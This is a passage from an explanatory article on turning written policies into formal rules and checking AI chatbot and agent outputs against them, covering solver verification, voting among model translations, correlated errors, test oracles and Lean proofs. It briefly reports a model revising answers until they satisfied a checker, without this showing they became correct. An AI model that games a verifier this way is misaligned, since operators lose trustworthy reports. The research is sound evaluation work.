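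Because the expected answers came from the compiled graph, the test shows that the engine and the researchers interpreted the graph in the same way. It could catch a fault in the export, such as a lost line or a prohibition that failed to override a permission, but not a mistake made earlier. If the model had wrongly given receptionists access to whole patient records, the expected answer would have been "permit", and the engine would have passed by permitting that access. In the earlier study, Habib and colleagues ran the same kind of test with 55 requests, all answered as expected, and said that it did not establish "source correctness".

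The standard export keeps conditions only as comments, so the engine granted more access than the policy did for 98 of the 715 permissions (13.7%). The test counted none of these cases as failures.

The researchers recommend the strict export, which lists conditional permissions separately and relies on the application to check them. When they repeated the 390 requests with this export, the engine refused 23 that it had granted before, and all 390 answers were again as expected. The expected answers to those 23 requests must therefore have changed from "permit" to "deny" with the export. If the expected answers had come from the policy text, they would have been the same in both runs, and at least one run would have failed.

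The strict export prevents these false approvals if the application does what the export relies on it to do, which the experiment did not test. It does not help the students in the registration example, because it keeps conditional prohibitions and applies them even when their conditions are not met. Exporting a duty also turns its "must" into a permission, and the Policy Machine does not check that anyone carries out the duty. Obligations with an event and a response stay in a separate table. The researchers registered one per dataset by hand, and all four worked.

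### Do stage scores predict the final result?

Multiplying the accuracy scores of each stage can badly underestimate the accuracy of the whole pipeline, as Text2NGAC shows. On the course-registration document, the stage that identifies the type of rule in each sentence was right for only 69.3% of sentences, yet the finished rules matched the reference for 97.3%. The next stage detected when a rule's structure did not fit its assigned type and sent the sentence back, which corrected 21 sentences.

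In *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, English, Walker and colleagues (2025) tested systems on the related task of translating instructions into temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". The benchmark is designed to score three stages separately. Lifting replaces the phrases that describe actions with placeholders. Translation turns the resulting sentence into a formula. Grounding then matches each placeholder to a named action, so that "drop off the long chair to the loading dock" becomes `deliver(bench, loading_dock)`. Grounding here is closer to choosing a variable from a schema than to finding the facts of a case.

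The table gives the best score at each stage for the three simulated settings, with the product of those scores added for comparison. The product is rough because the lifting score measures the average overlap between the chosen phrases and the right ones.

| Measure | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
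| Grounding, every name in the sentence right | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| Product of the three | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Reported end-to-end accuracy | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

The stage scores correctly show that grounding is the bottleneck and the warehouse is the hardest setting, but they are poor predictors of the final figures. In the warehouse, the whole pipeline appears to be right more than three times as often as its weakest stage, which should not be possible if both scores count only fully correct answers.

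This is probably because the end-to-end score is more lenient. It is almost identical to the result of another test in the same study, which checks whether a formula accepts one example sequence of events and rejects another. A wrong formula can pass that test. For example, if a policy allows refunds within 24 hours, a formula with a 48-hour deadline would still correctly accept a request made after two hours and reject one made after 72. English and colleagues used small models that newer ones have since overtaken, and built their sentences from 43 templates, so the percentages matter less than the mismatch between the measures.

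*NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) has an even wider gap between a stage that tested perfectly and a weak final result. A model translates requirements into a restricted form of English, which ordinary code then converts into temporal logic. Quansah and Bonnah tested the conversion on 15 million formulas and found no errors. They also filtered out formulas that do not parse, can never be true or are always true. Of all outputs, 86.2% passed the filter but only 27.8% were equivalent to the reference formula, so about two thirds of those that passed were wrong by that standard.

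Quansah and Bonnah examined 100 of the errors that had passed. The most common fault, at 41%, was an operator that covered the wrong part of the sentence. For example, the system might write "if p holds until q, then r" where the requirement meant "p holds until the point where q implies r". Both formulas are valid and have the same parts, as with the misplaced alternatives in the airline's cancellation rule. The converter had preserved the model's output.

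Stage scores can also go out of date when a vendor updates a model. The Text2NGAC study tested a single model with the pipeline's rewritten sentences and glossary lookup, but without the later steps in which several models vote and the rules are refined. The model matched the reference for 80.8% of the sentences in one health-record document. When Habib and colleagues reran the test after the vendor had updated the model, it matched 58.5%. Removing the glossary lookup lowered the score by 62.4 percentage points with the older version but did not lower it with the newer one. The full pipeline's score of 99.6% on that document also came from the older version, and the researchers had not rerun the full pipeline on it with the newer one.

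## Comparing several translations of the same text

A pipeline can translate the same text several times and compare the results, whereas judges and back-translations examine one translation at a time. Suppose three translators each mistranslate 10% of sentences. If their errors are independent, all three will mistranslate about one sentence in a thousand, and even then they may write three different wrong rules. So if all three write the same rule, it is almost certainly right.

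When two translations differ in meaning, either a translator has made a mistake or the text is ambiguous. The one-in-a-thousand figure holds only if the translators' errors are independent, but in experiments, both programmers and language models have made correlated errors.

### Voting on answers and comparing formulas

The simplest comparison is a vote on answers. LINC, a research system, has one model translate a problem several times, runs a solver on each translation and takes the most common verdict (valid, invalid or unknown). With so few verdicts, translations can agree by accident. Suppose one model translates the no-travel sentence of the refund policy as

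`flight_operated and not travelled → not refund`

and another drops a condition:

`not travelled → not refund`

Under both rules, a passenger who overslept gets no refund, so a vote on that case reveals no disagreement. A solver that compares the formulas searches for any case in which they differ, and it finds one in which the passenger's flight was cancelled.

Comparing the formulas as text would count equivalent translations as different. One model might write the deadline as `hours_to_request > 24 → not refund` and another as `refund → hours_to_request ≤ 24`. A solver can prove that these agree in every case. Matching names was enough to count votes in NOMOS because its model chose conditions from a fixed list.

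A solver can compare formulas only if they use the same variables, so the translators must share a schema. If that schema lacks a variable the policy needs, the translators can all produce the same wrong rule, as in the round trip.

### Three translations of every answer

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how AWS's Automated Reasoning checks service compares formulas. An airline could use it to check what its chatbot tells customers about refunds.

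The service turns the policy into rules before any customer asks a question. It splits the document into passages, and a model translates each one into variables and rules. If a declaration is invalid, the model gets the error message and tries again. Code then groups variables with similar descriptions, gives each group a single name and removes duplicate rules. People can review and edit the result, but the service translates each passage only once, so there is no second version of the rules to compare.

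The comparison happens later, when the chatbot answers a customer. Three models each translate the question and answer into premises (the facts of the case) and a conclusion. "You asked after 30 hours, so you get no refund" has the premise `hours_to_request = 30` and the conclusion `not refund`. The service gives each such claim a confidence score, which is the share of the three translations that logically imply it. A translation doesn't count if it makes the premises impossible, because it would then imply any conclusion.

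An and colleagues call this a check for equivalence, but the test works in one direction only. Suppose two models write

`hours_to_request = 2 and not flight_operated → refund`

and the third leaves out the time:

`not flight_operated → refund`

The shorter claim implies the longer one, because a refund that follows from the cancellation alone also follows from the cancellation plus another fact. The longer claim therefore scores 3/3, while the shorter one scores 1/3 because the other two translations don't imply it. This scoring favours the longer, more cautious claim.

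By default, all three translations must support a claim. The solver then compares the claim with the policy's rules, and the service returns one of seven verdicts. The examples below use the original three refund rules.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | An answer with hundreds of connected claims |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations support the claim | "They turned me away" means denied boarding to one model and a late arrival to another |
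| NoTranslations | The schema has no variables for the text | A question about the weather |
| Impossible | The facts contradict the rules | A passenger was denied boarding on a flight that operated, and did not travel |
| Invalid | The rules rule out the conclusion | "You asked after 30 hours, so you get a refund" |
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules | "You asked after 30 hours, so you get no refund" |
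| Satisfiable | The conclusion may be true or false | "You asked after two hours, so you get a refund" |

The service gives these verdicts precedence in the order shown, so contradictory rules cannot "prove" a claim.

An and colleagues show the benefit of the solver with a park's admission fees. A senior citizen has $35.40, and a chatbot answers that this is not enough for a low-season visit. The answer is wrong because the park sells credits at 60 cents on the dollar. Admission costs $35.75 with the senior discount, but paying with credits lowers it to $35.34, even though the discount is smaller. The solver found this case and returned Satisfiable. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both called the chatbot's answer valid, on the grounds that the smaller discount made credits pointless, so a vote between the two models would have approved it.

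The solver's result still depends on the interpretation of the policy used in the translation. The policy says that a 10% tax "applies to the final expense", and the formal rules apply it to what the visitor spends. If the park taxed the full admission fee instead, the same visit would cost $35.94 and the chatbot's answer would be correct.

### Fewer false approvals and far fewer correct ones

An and colleagues tested the service on questions and answers about written policies from ConditionalQA, a public dataset. They made wrong answers by mechanically altering correct ones, for example by removing a necessary condition or reversing a yes or no. The set had 377 valid items and 186 that were not valid. They ran each of the 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions, using automatically generated rules that no one had vetted.

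The table compares the service with LINC, a single Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge that reads the policy and reasons before deciding, and SelfCheckGPT, which checks a model's sampled responses for inconsistencies. A false approval is a Valid verdict on an item that is not valid. Recall is the share of valid items that a method approves. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Correct approvals | False approvals | "Soundness" | Recall | Accuracy | Approvals that are wrong |
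|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 28.0% | 50.2% | 7.8% |
| AWS, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 16.9% | 43.5% | 6.8% |
| AWS, all three agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 14.9% | 42.4% | 5.6% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 6.6% | 37.4% | 1.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 55.0% | 67.0% | 7.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT | 976 | 118 | 93.0% | 86.3% | 83.8% | 10.8% |

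Requiring all three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 false approvals, but it also removed 148 of the 317 correct ones. Most of the improvement in soundness came from approving fewer items. Discarding approvals at random until 179 were left would have left about 14 false ones, compared with the 10 observed. A difference of four could easily be chance, especially since each item appears three times.

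LINC made one false approval but failed to formalize 696 of the 1,689 items. Only LINC and the two AWS versions that compare translations reached the researchers' target of 99% soundness.

### What 99.4% soundness means

Logicians call a system sound if everything it proves is true. An and colleagues use the word for a rate:

`soundness = 1 − false approvals / all decisions`

Ten of the service's 1,689 decisions were false approvals, so it scores 99.4% on the share of decisions that were not false approvals. The denominator includes every request that the service declined to approve, so a checker that never approves anything scores 100%. A checker that approved 30 of the 1,689 items at random would also make about ten false approvals and score about 99.4%. For a customer who has just received an approved answer, the relevant figure is the share of approvals that were wrong, which was ten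 of 179, or 5.6%.

An and colleagues defend their choice of metric by pointing to the service's users, operators who run chatbots that handle thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to end in a wrong approval. A missed approval causes a delay but doesn't mislead anyone, because the operator can ask the model to revise the answer or send the customer to a person. The researchers acknowledge that the metric rewards abstention, so they also report recall.

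Soundness is a reasonable measure of an operator's exposure, but the figure from this test doesn't apply to other chatbots, because it depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. A third of the answers in the test were invalid. Suppose the checker approves valid and invalid answers at the same rates as in the test. If only 5% of a chatbot's answers were wrong, soundness would rise to 99.9% and 0.6% of approvals would be wrong. If half its answers were wrong, soundness would still be 99.1%, but 10.7% of approvals would be wrong.

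In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses from LLMs" but does not explain how it measured this. The paper's only figure near 99% for the service is for soundness rather than accuracy. Its accuracy with full agreement was 42.4%, and it detected 14.9% of the correct answers. Approving every answer would have been 67% accurate on this test, because two thirds of the items were valid.

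Low recall matters less if a model can revise rejected answers so that they pass. An and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses by giving a model the service's feedback and letting it rewrite answers that had not passed. The share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46% in three rounds. Because the service decided what was Valid, this shows only that the model learned to satisfy the service. Answers that started as Impossible never became Valid, even within five rounds, because rewriting an answer cannot repair a contradiction in the rules.

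### Several hours with Ryanair's refund policy

All three translations of an answer are checked against the same rules, so their agreement does not protect against a mistake in those rules. An and colleagues tried the other remedy, human vetting, on Ryanair's refund policy. They tested the rules before and after vetting on 62 items, some copied from the policy and others written by a model or by three people.

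| Measure | Before vetting | After vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approvals | 11 | 20 |
| False approvals | 2 | 0 |
| Valid items not approved | 33 | 24 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

One test question came from a passenger who did not travel because the airline had denied her boarding. The service returned Impossible and identified the same two conflicting rules as in the constructed refund policy. This time the conflict was in a real document, which states the general rule near the beginning and lists the exceptions later. An and colleagues found that Impossible verdicts consistently indicated faults of this kind.

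Other problems needed a decision about what the policy meant. The document did not make clear what happens if someone dies on the day of travel. It also offered refunds for delays of at least five hours without saying whether a passenger who took the delayed flight could claim one. Three models could easily give the same answer to either question, but only Ryanair can decide whether it is correct.

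Vetting improved both soundness and recall, whereas comparing translations improved one at the expense of the other. But the evidence is weak, because the reviewers had run some of the tests while editing the rules, and only about a third of the items were held out. Even if all the tests had been new, 20 correct approvals out of 20 would be consistent with a true error rate of up to 14%. The vetted rules also approved fewer than half of the valid items.

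The work took "several person-hours" for one airline's refund policy. When the researchers ran the service on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At five minutes a rule, reading them all once would take about 120 hours.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Engineers relied on agreement between separately written programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the output that most versions produce. The idea comes from hardware, where spare parts help because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that it does not immediately follow that redundancy helps software, which fails because of faults in its design.

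The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They used a specification that an earlier experiment had already debugged. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and then ran on a million more. A version failed a test if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

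Of the 27 versions, six never failed, and 23, including those six, were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

Students at the two universities made some of the same mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson attributed the first mistake to a poor understanding of numerical analysis and the second to a poor understanding of geometry. They did not think the specification was ambiguous.

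Knight and Leveson's experiment covered one small program, and they wrote that voting might still help, though less than the theory predicted. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli later argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability required of life-critical software.

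Instead of voting, a system can also compare two versions and switch to a fallback when they disagree. Two programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310, and if their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected and the crew used backup procedures. AWS's service similarly withholds approval when translations disagree. This works well when there is a safe fallback, but it can't help when both versions make the same mistake.

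### Why separate translators make the same mistakes

Translators can fail together without ever communicating, simply because some sentences are harder than others. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, trace the theory to Eckhardt and Lee. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen translator gets sentence x wrong. The average error rate is the mean of θ over all sentences. If two translators work separately, the probability that both get a randomly chosen sentence wrong is

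`mean(θ²) = mean(θ)² + variance(θ)`

The first term on the right is how often the translators would fail together if their failures were independent. The variance is zero only if every sentence is equally hard, so in any real policy they will fail together more often than that.

Suppose 90% of a policy's sentences are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 40%. The average error rate is 4.9%. If three translators failed independently at that rate on every sentence, all three would fail on about one sentence in 8,500. The actual rate is about one in 156, and nearly all of those failures are on the hard sentences.

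Littlewood and Miller extended the theory to versions produced by different methods, A and B:

`mean(θ_A × θ_B) = mean(θ_A) × mean(θ_B) + covariance(θ_A, θ_B)`

If one method tends to get right the sentences that the other gets wrong, the covariance between their failure rates can be negative, and both fail on the same sentence less often than independence predicts. Using two translators therefore helps most when they tend to fail on different sentences. Models from two companies provide this benefit only if their failures differ in this way.

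### Language models make each other's mistakes

Ron and colleagues repeated the missile experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many agents made the same geometric mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

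Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, mainly because it overruled a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, compared with 419 for the worst group. But more than half the single programs never failed, so choosing a good program could work as well as voting.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and simulated majority votes among the programs. Groups of three achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. Groups drawn from a single model achieved 27%, and changing the prompt made little difference. No combination was more reliable than the best model alone.

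The results from Nogueira and colleagues are probably optimistic for policies, because they chose problems with precise specifications and a single correct behaviour, which few policies have. The programs also failed together more often on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, and a policy's deadlines and limits create many edge cases.

When models mistranslate the same sentence, comparing their translations reveals the problem only if their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models chose the same wrong answers on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

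The overlap was even greater on questions about Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select the correct answer when a model had given it.

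None of these studies measured translations of policies. Models should write identical wrong rules less often than they choose identical wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, because a sentence can be mistranslated into many different formulas, while a question has only a few wrong options. A shared schema reduces this difference.

The AWS experiment allows a rough check of whether translations fail independently on a policy task. With one translation, the service wrongly approved 4.8% of the answers that were not valid. If three translations led to false approvals independently, all three would do so for about one such answer in 9,000. The test would then probably have produced no false approvals shared by all three, but it produced ten. Some may come from mistakes the three models shared and others from errors in the common rules, but An and colleagues do not separate the two causes.

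### Checking the source after the vote

When translators share a mistake, adding another translation is unlikely to reveal it, but checking against the source might. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, compared the two approaches on ContractNLI, a benchmark in which systems judge whether a contract supports a given statement. In their system, a model extracts facts from the contract twice, and a solver derives an answer from each set. If the answers agree, a model can check each fact the solver used against the text of the contract. They kept the extracted facts fixed and switched only this check on or off, so any difference in results must come from the check.

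| Model | Wrong answers that survived agreement | Wrong answers withheld by the source check | Correct answers also withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 252 | 63 (25%) | 51 |
| Seed | 128 | 8 (6%) | 14 |

The source check caught some of the errors that agreement had missed but left most in place. It withheld more wrong answers than correct ones with DeepSeek, but nearly two correct answers for every wrong one with Seed. The Seed result was still much better than withholding answers at random, because only about one in eight of the answers Seed went on to give was wrong. Li and colleagues warn that the model checking the source may misread it in the same way as the model that extracted the facts.

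Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts removes random errors but not misreadings that the attempts share. Let β be the fraction of questions on which each attempt is more likely than not to produce the same wrong answer. On all other questions, each attempt is more likely than not to be right. If the attempts are otherwise independent, the error rate of the majority vote approaches β as the number of attempts grows.

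In a test of 240 legal questions, Li and colleagues sorted five models by whether their two attempts tended to make the same mistake or different ones. They compared the full system, which withholds an answer when the attempts disagree, with the better of two methods that let the model answer directly. Of the three models whose mistakes differed, two answered more questions correctly with the full system and one did equally well. The two models that repeated their mistakes, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, each scored 7.9 percentage points lower with the full system. The researchers sorted the models after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. It suggests that a developer should measure how often the translators make the same error before relying on their agreement. This measurement requires texts with known correct translations.

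## Running the rules on test cases

Translating a whole policy correctly takes a lot of work, but the right decision in a single case is often easy to state. Each test runs the rules on the facts of one request, such as a passenger asking for a refund 30 hours after booking, and compares the result with an expected answer. Tests can catch mistakes even when the rules are well formed and consistent. How much a passed test proves depends on where the expected answer came from.

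### Three sources of expected answers

In software testing, a test oracle is the source of the expected answer, and the oracle problem is the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one. For a policy test, the oracle can be the rules themselves, a model that reads the policy, or a person.

The earlier misreading of the first refund sentence counts the 24 hours back from departure. A passenger who asks for a refund ten minutes after booking a flight for next month is then refused, although her request is on time under the policy.

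| Source of the expected answer | Expected answer | Test result | What the test checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules | Refuse | Pass | Whether the engine applies the rules as written |
| A model reading the policy | On time, unless it misreads the sentence in the same way | Probably fail | Whether two readings agree |
| A person who knows the policy | On time | Fail | Whether the rules match that person's understanding |

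Answers taken from the rules are useful when a developer moves the rules to a new engine and wants the same decisions as before. Habib and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 390 access requests. Only answers from the other two sources can show that a rule misstates the policy.

A tester also has to find the cases, which can come from a different source than the answers. For example, a program can generate cases from the rules, and a person can then decide the correct answer for each.

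### A request at exactly 24 hours

Suppose a tester checks the deadline rule with requests at 10 and 30 hours. The correct rule accepts the first and rejects the second, but so do several incorrect rules.

| Rule | 10 hours | 24 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse after more than 24 hours | Not refused | Not refused | Refused |
| Refuse at 24 hours or more | Not refused | Refused | Refused |
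| Refuse after more than 12 hours | Not refused | Refused | Refused |
| Refuse after more than 29 hours | Not refused | Not refused | Refused |

A request at exactly 24 hours shows whether the rule's limit is "less than 24" or "at most 24". To rule out the other limits, the tester also needs requests one minute before and one minute after the deadline. If a developer deliberately put each of the three wrong limits into the rule, the tests at 10 and 30 hours would catch none of them.

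Real test sets also leave a gap around a rule's limit. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) shows examples that a model wrote for an airline's 24-hour cancellation rule. The allowed request comes 18 hours after booking and the forbidden one comes 36 hours after, so a formal rule with any limit between those times would pass both tests.

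The test at exactly 24 hours needs an expected answer, and the phrase "within 24 hours" may not make that answer clear. Most readers would probably count the request as on time, but only the policy's owner can settle it. Other policies are clear at the boundary. The car assistant that closes windows open "more than 20%" should not close a window that is open exactly 20%.

The choice can affect more people than it seems. If the booking tool rounds down to whole hours, every request made between 24 and 25 hours after booking is tested against the rule as if it were made at exactly 24 hours.

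### Amazon's scenarios and question-and-answer tests

AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* describes two kinds of test for the company's Automated Reasoning checks. One uses scenarios, which are sets of variable values that the rules permit. The service generates the scenarios and shows those most likely to be wrong first, and a person judges whether each could really happen.

For a policy that grants parental leave after 12 months of full-time work, a scenario might contain `isFullTime = true`, `tenureMonths = 3` and `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. A reviewer who knows the policy rejects this scenario and explains why in ordinary language. The service then proposes new rules for the reviewer to accept. If the reviewer approves a scenario, the service saves it as a test to check that the rules still allow that combination.

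Scenarios generated from the rules can still expose a wrong rule, because a person judges them. They are better at exposing rules that are too lenient than rules that are too strict, since the generator never produces a case that the rules exclude. For example, the original refund rules exclude any passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that then left without her. The generator could show her only as someone who was denied boarding and travelled anyway, which an alert reviewer might question.

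In a question-and-answer test, the tester supplies a chatbot's answer in prose, usually with a customer's question, and the verdict the service should return. For example, an employee who has worked full-time for 2 years asks whether they can take parental leave, the chatbot says yes, and the tester expects Valid. To pass, the service must turn "2 years" into `tenureMonths = 24` (fact grounding), and the rules must then grant the leave.

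Using both kinds of test helps locate a fault. If a reviewer has approved the scenarios but the leave question fails, the fault is most likely in the translation of the question. AWS advises testers to check the translated values first. A value of 2 instead of 24 suggests the variable's description doesn't mention months. If the values are right, the tester compares the rules behind the verdict with the source document.

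Question-and-answer tests alone can miss two errors that cancel each other out. Suppose a rule requires one month of service instead of 12, and the system translates "2 years" as 2 months. The answer is still Valid. The scenario with three months of service would expose the faulty rule.

A passed test may also cover less than the tester intended. A Valid verdict applies only to the claims the service could translate. When an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst of their verdicts, so a test that expects Invalid can pass because of a different claim from the one the tester meant to check.

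### Repairing rules until the tests pass

AWS announced automatic policy repairs on 23 June 2026 in *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*. In one workflow, a customer supplies tests in ordinary language and the system works out which changes would make the policy pass them. Another rewrites variable descriptions and types to reduce ambiguous translations. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes a process for "turning failing policies into passing ones". According to a published summary of that post, the customer approves every change before it takes effect.

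The approval matters because several different rules can usually pass the same few tests. Suppose the refund rule has a 48-hour limit by mistake, and the tests are again at 10 and 30 hours. The 30-hour test fails. A limit of 24 hours would fix it, but so would a limit of 12 or 29, or an extra rule that refuses requests made at exactly 30 hours. The test results can't show which repair is right, so the person approving the repair has to check it against the policy sentence.

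A wrong expected answer is worse than a missing test, because the workflow would try to change a correct rule to match it.

Tests used to repair the rules also lose most of their value as evidence, because the repair was designed to pass them. To find out whether the rules have improved, a developer needs tests that were not used in the repair.

### Tests made from the same reading as the rules

Automatically generated tests can repeat the mistakes of the rules they are supposed to check. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* extracts elements from each access-control sentence and uses them to write both the rule and its tests. A positive test makes a request that the rule should allow, and a negative test makes one that it should deny. If the extraction step turns "nurses" into "doctors", the rule allows doctors, the positive test requests access as a doctor, and the test passes even though the rule is wrong.

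The developers ran the pipeline on 485 access-control statements. It accepted 389 of them as valid policies and produced 371 that compiled.

| Who wrote the tests | Positive tests passed | Negative tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A language model | 82.2% | 98.9% |
| Ordinary code | 62.1% | 97.1% |

The high pass rate on negative tests is weak evidence because the rules deny whatever they do not explicitly allow, so a policy that allowed nothing would pass every negative test.

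Positive tests are more demanding, but the developers blame most of the failures on badly generated tests rather than faulty rules. They may be right, since the pass rate fell by 20 points when ordinary code generated the tests. If they are, a failed test doesn't show that the rule is wrong. A wrong rule can also pass, because the test and the rule share an interpretation. To reduce these shared errors, the developers plan to generate tests independently, using separate models or people.

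The pipeline also rejected 96 of the 485 statements, although the input file contained only access-control statements, and generated neither a rule nor a test for them. Of all 485 statements, 63% got a rule that passed its model-written positive test.

Policy→Tests, a system by Datla and colleagues, extracts rules from governance documents. For each rule, it uses a model to determine whether an objective pass-or-fail check is possible and what evidence the check would need, such as logs, configuration files or the inputs and outputs of the system being checked. When inputs and outputs are enough, a model writes harmless prompts that should pass and hostile prompts meant to provoke a violation.

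| Document | Distinct rules | Judged testable | Testable from inputs and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 8–15 | 51 | 33.3% | 0 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 117 | 43.6% | 7 |
| HIPAA Privacy Rule (US health data) | 77 | 85.7% | 31 |
| Microsoft Responsible AI Standard | 140 | 75.0% | 7 |

Prompts can therefore test only 45 of these 385 rules. A system could pass every generated prompt without being checked against the other 340, which include all the rules from the EU AI Act.

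In a case study, Datla and colleagues turned three HIPAA rules into guardrails for an assistant and sent it 60 prompts, 40 of them obfuscated or composite. With the guardrails in place, the violation rate fell from 34% to 5%. The model that judged the responses worked from descriptions of the rules, so the study shows that the guardrails enforced those rules. If a rule had misstated HIPAA, the judge would have applied the same misstatement.

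### Sixty-one tests written by hand

Zwerdling and colleagues' study is more informative because they scored their rules on tests the pipeline had not generated. Their system, built at IBM, produces guard code for each of an airline agent's tools. It uses the airline policy from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark used for NOMOS.

1. A model maps the policy to the agent's 14 tools and records the sentences that support each item.
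2. It writes examples of requests that comply with each item and requests that violate it.
3. A model turns the examples into tests and invents the replies of other tools, such as two free seats when the customer wants three.
4. A model writes the guard code, runs the tests and revises the code until they all pass or it runs out of attempts.

One of the researchers then wrote 61 separate tests for the six tools that change data, and another reviewed them. The table shows the average pass rate across tools.

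| Model that wrote the guard code | Who mapped the policy to the tools | Hand-written tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | People | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | People | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | People | 72% |
| GPT-4o | People | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 75% |

Even with a mapping made by people, the best guard code failed 18% of the independent tests after all its revisions. With a generated mapping, the failure rate was seven points higher. Replacing one stage's output with a human version shows how much that stage contributes to the errors, and here writing the code contributed more than generating the mapping. Newer models would probably score higher, but the comparison would still be worth making. Yu and colleagues point out that generated tests provide assurance only for the cases they cover.

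The guards failed more often on requests they should have allowed than on violations. Zwerdling and colleagues attribute this to coding errors that stopped a guard from finishing. In live runs on 22 tasks, the guards raised the agent's success rate from 45% to 68.5%. These tasks were chosen because the user asks for something the policy forbids, so they offer little chance to notice wrongly refused requests.

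Each generated test targets one policy item, so the tests can miss violations that arise from a series of actions. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes workflows that satisfy every individual check and still violate the policy. Suppose an agent may refund up to $200 without a manager's approval. Three refunds of $150 for the same ticket would each pass, and only a test that runs the whole sequence would reveal that they total $450, which exceeds the limit.

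### Proving that a checker matches its specification

A proof can cover every possible input, which no set of tests can do. Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *interwhen*, have a model write three things in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check:

- a specification of each policy rule
- a checker that decides whether an agent's work satisfies the specification
- a proof that the checker's decisions always match the specification

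People then have to review only the specification. That review is essential, because the model also wrote the specification and no proof connects it to the policy text.

The researchers used the checkers to correct an agent during telecom tasks from τ²-bench. The agent scored 32.2% without checkers, 83.8% with Lean checkers verified by automatic proofs, and 87.7% with Python checkers that people had validated.

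The experiment also shows that expected answers can differ from the written policy. In the Python version, checkers based on the policy alone raised the score to only 42.1%. The researchers then studied a small number of recorded runs and added rules for what the policy seemed to leave out, which raised the score to 71.1%. For example, the policy allowed a data top-up of at most 2 GB, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB.

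Bhat and colleagues call the policy incomplete, but an auditor could equally call the added requirement unfaithful, since it would block a 1 GB top-up that the text allows. The higher score shows better agreement with the benchmark's expected answers, which here differs from agreement with the policy.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy already written in Lean and proves that the program that approves or blocks each tool call follows the policy's formal meaning. Agents built on five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the system and none with it. The Lean policy also determined which calls counted as forbidden, so this result confirms that enforcement worked but does not test how well the Lean version matches the original prose.

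### Turning uncheckable rules into advice

A pipeline also needs a way to handle rules that it cannot turn into reliable checks. The car assistant in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* keeps such rules as advice.

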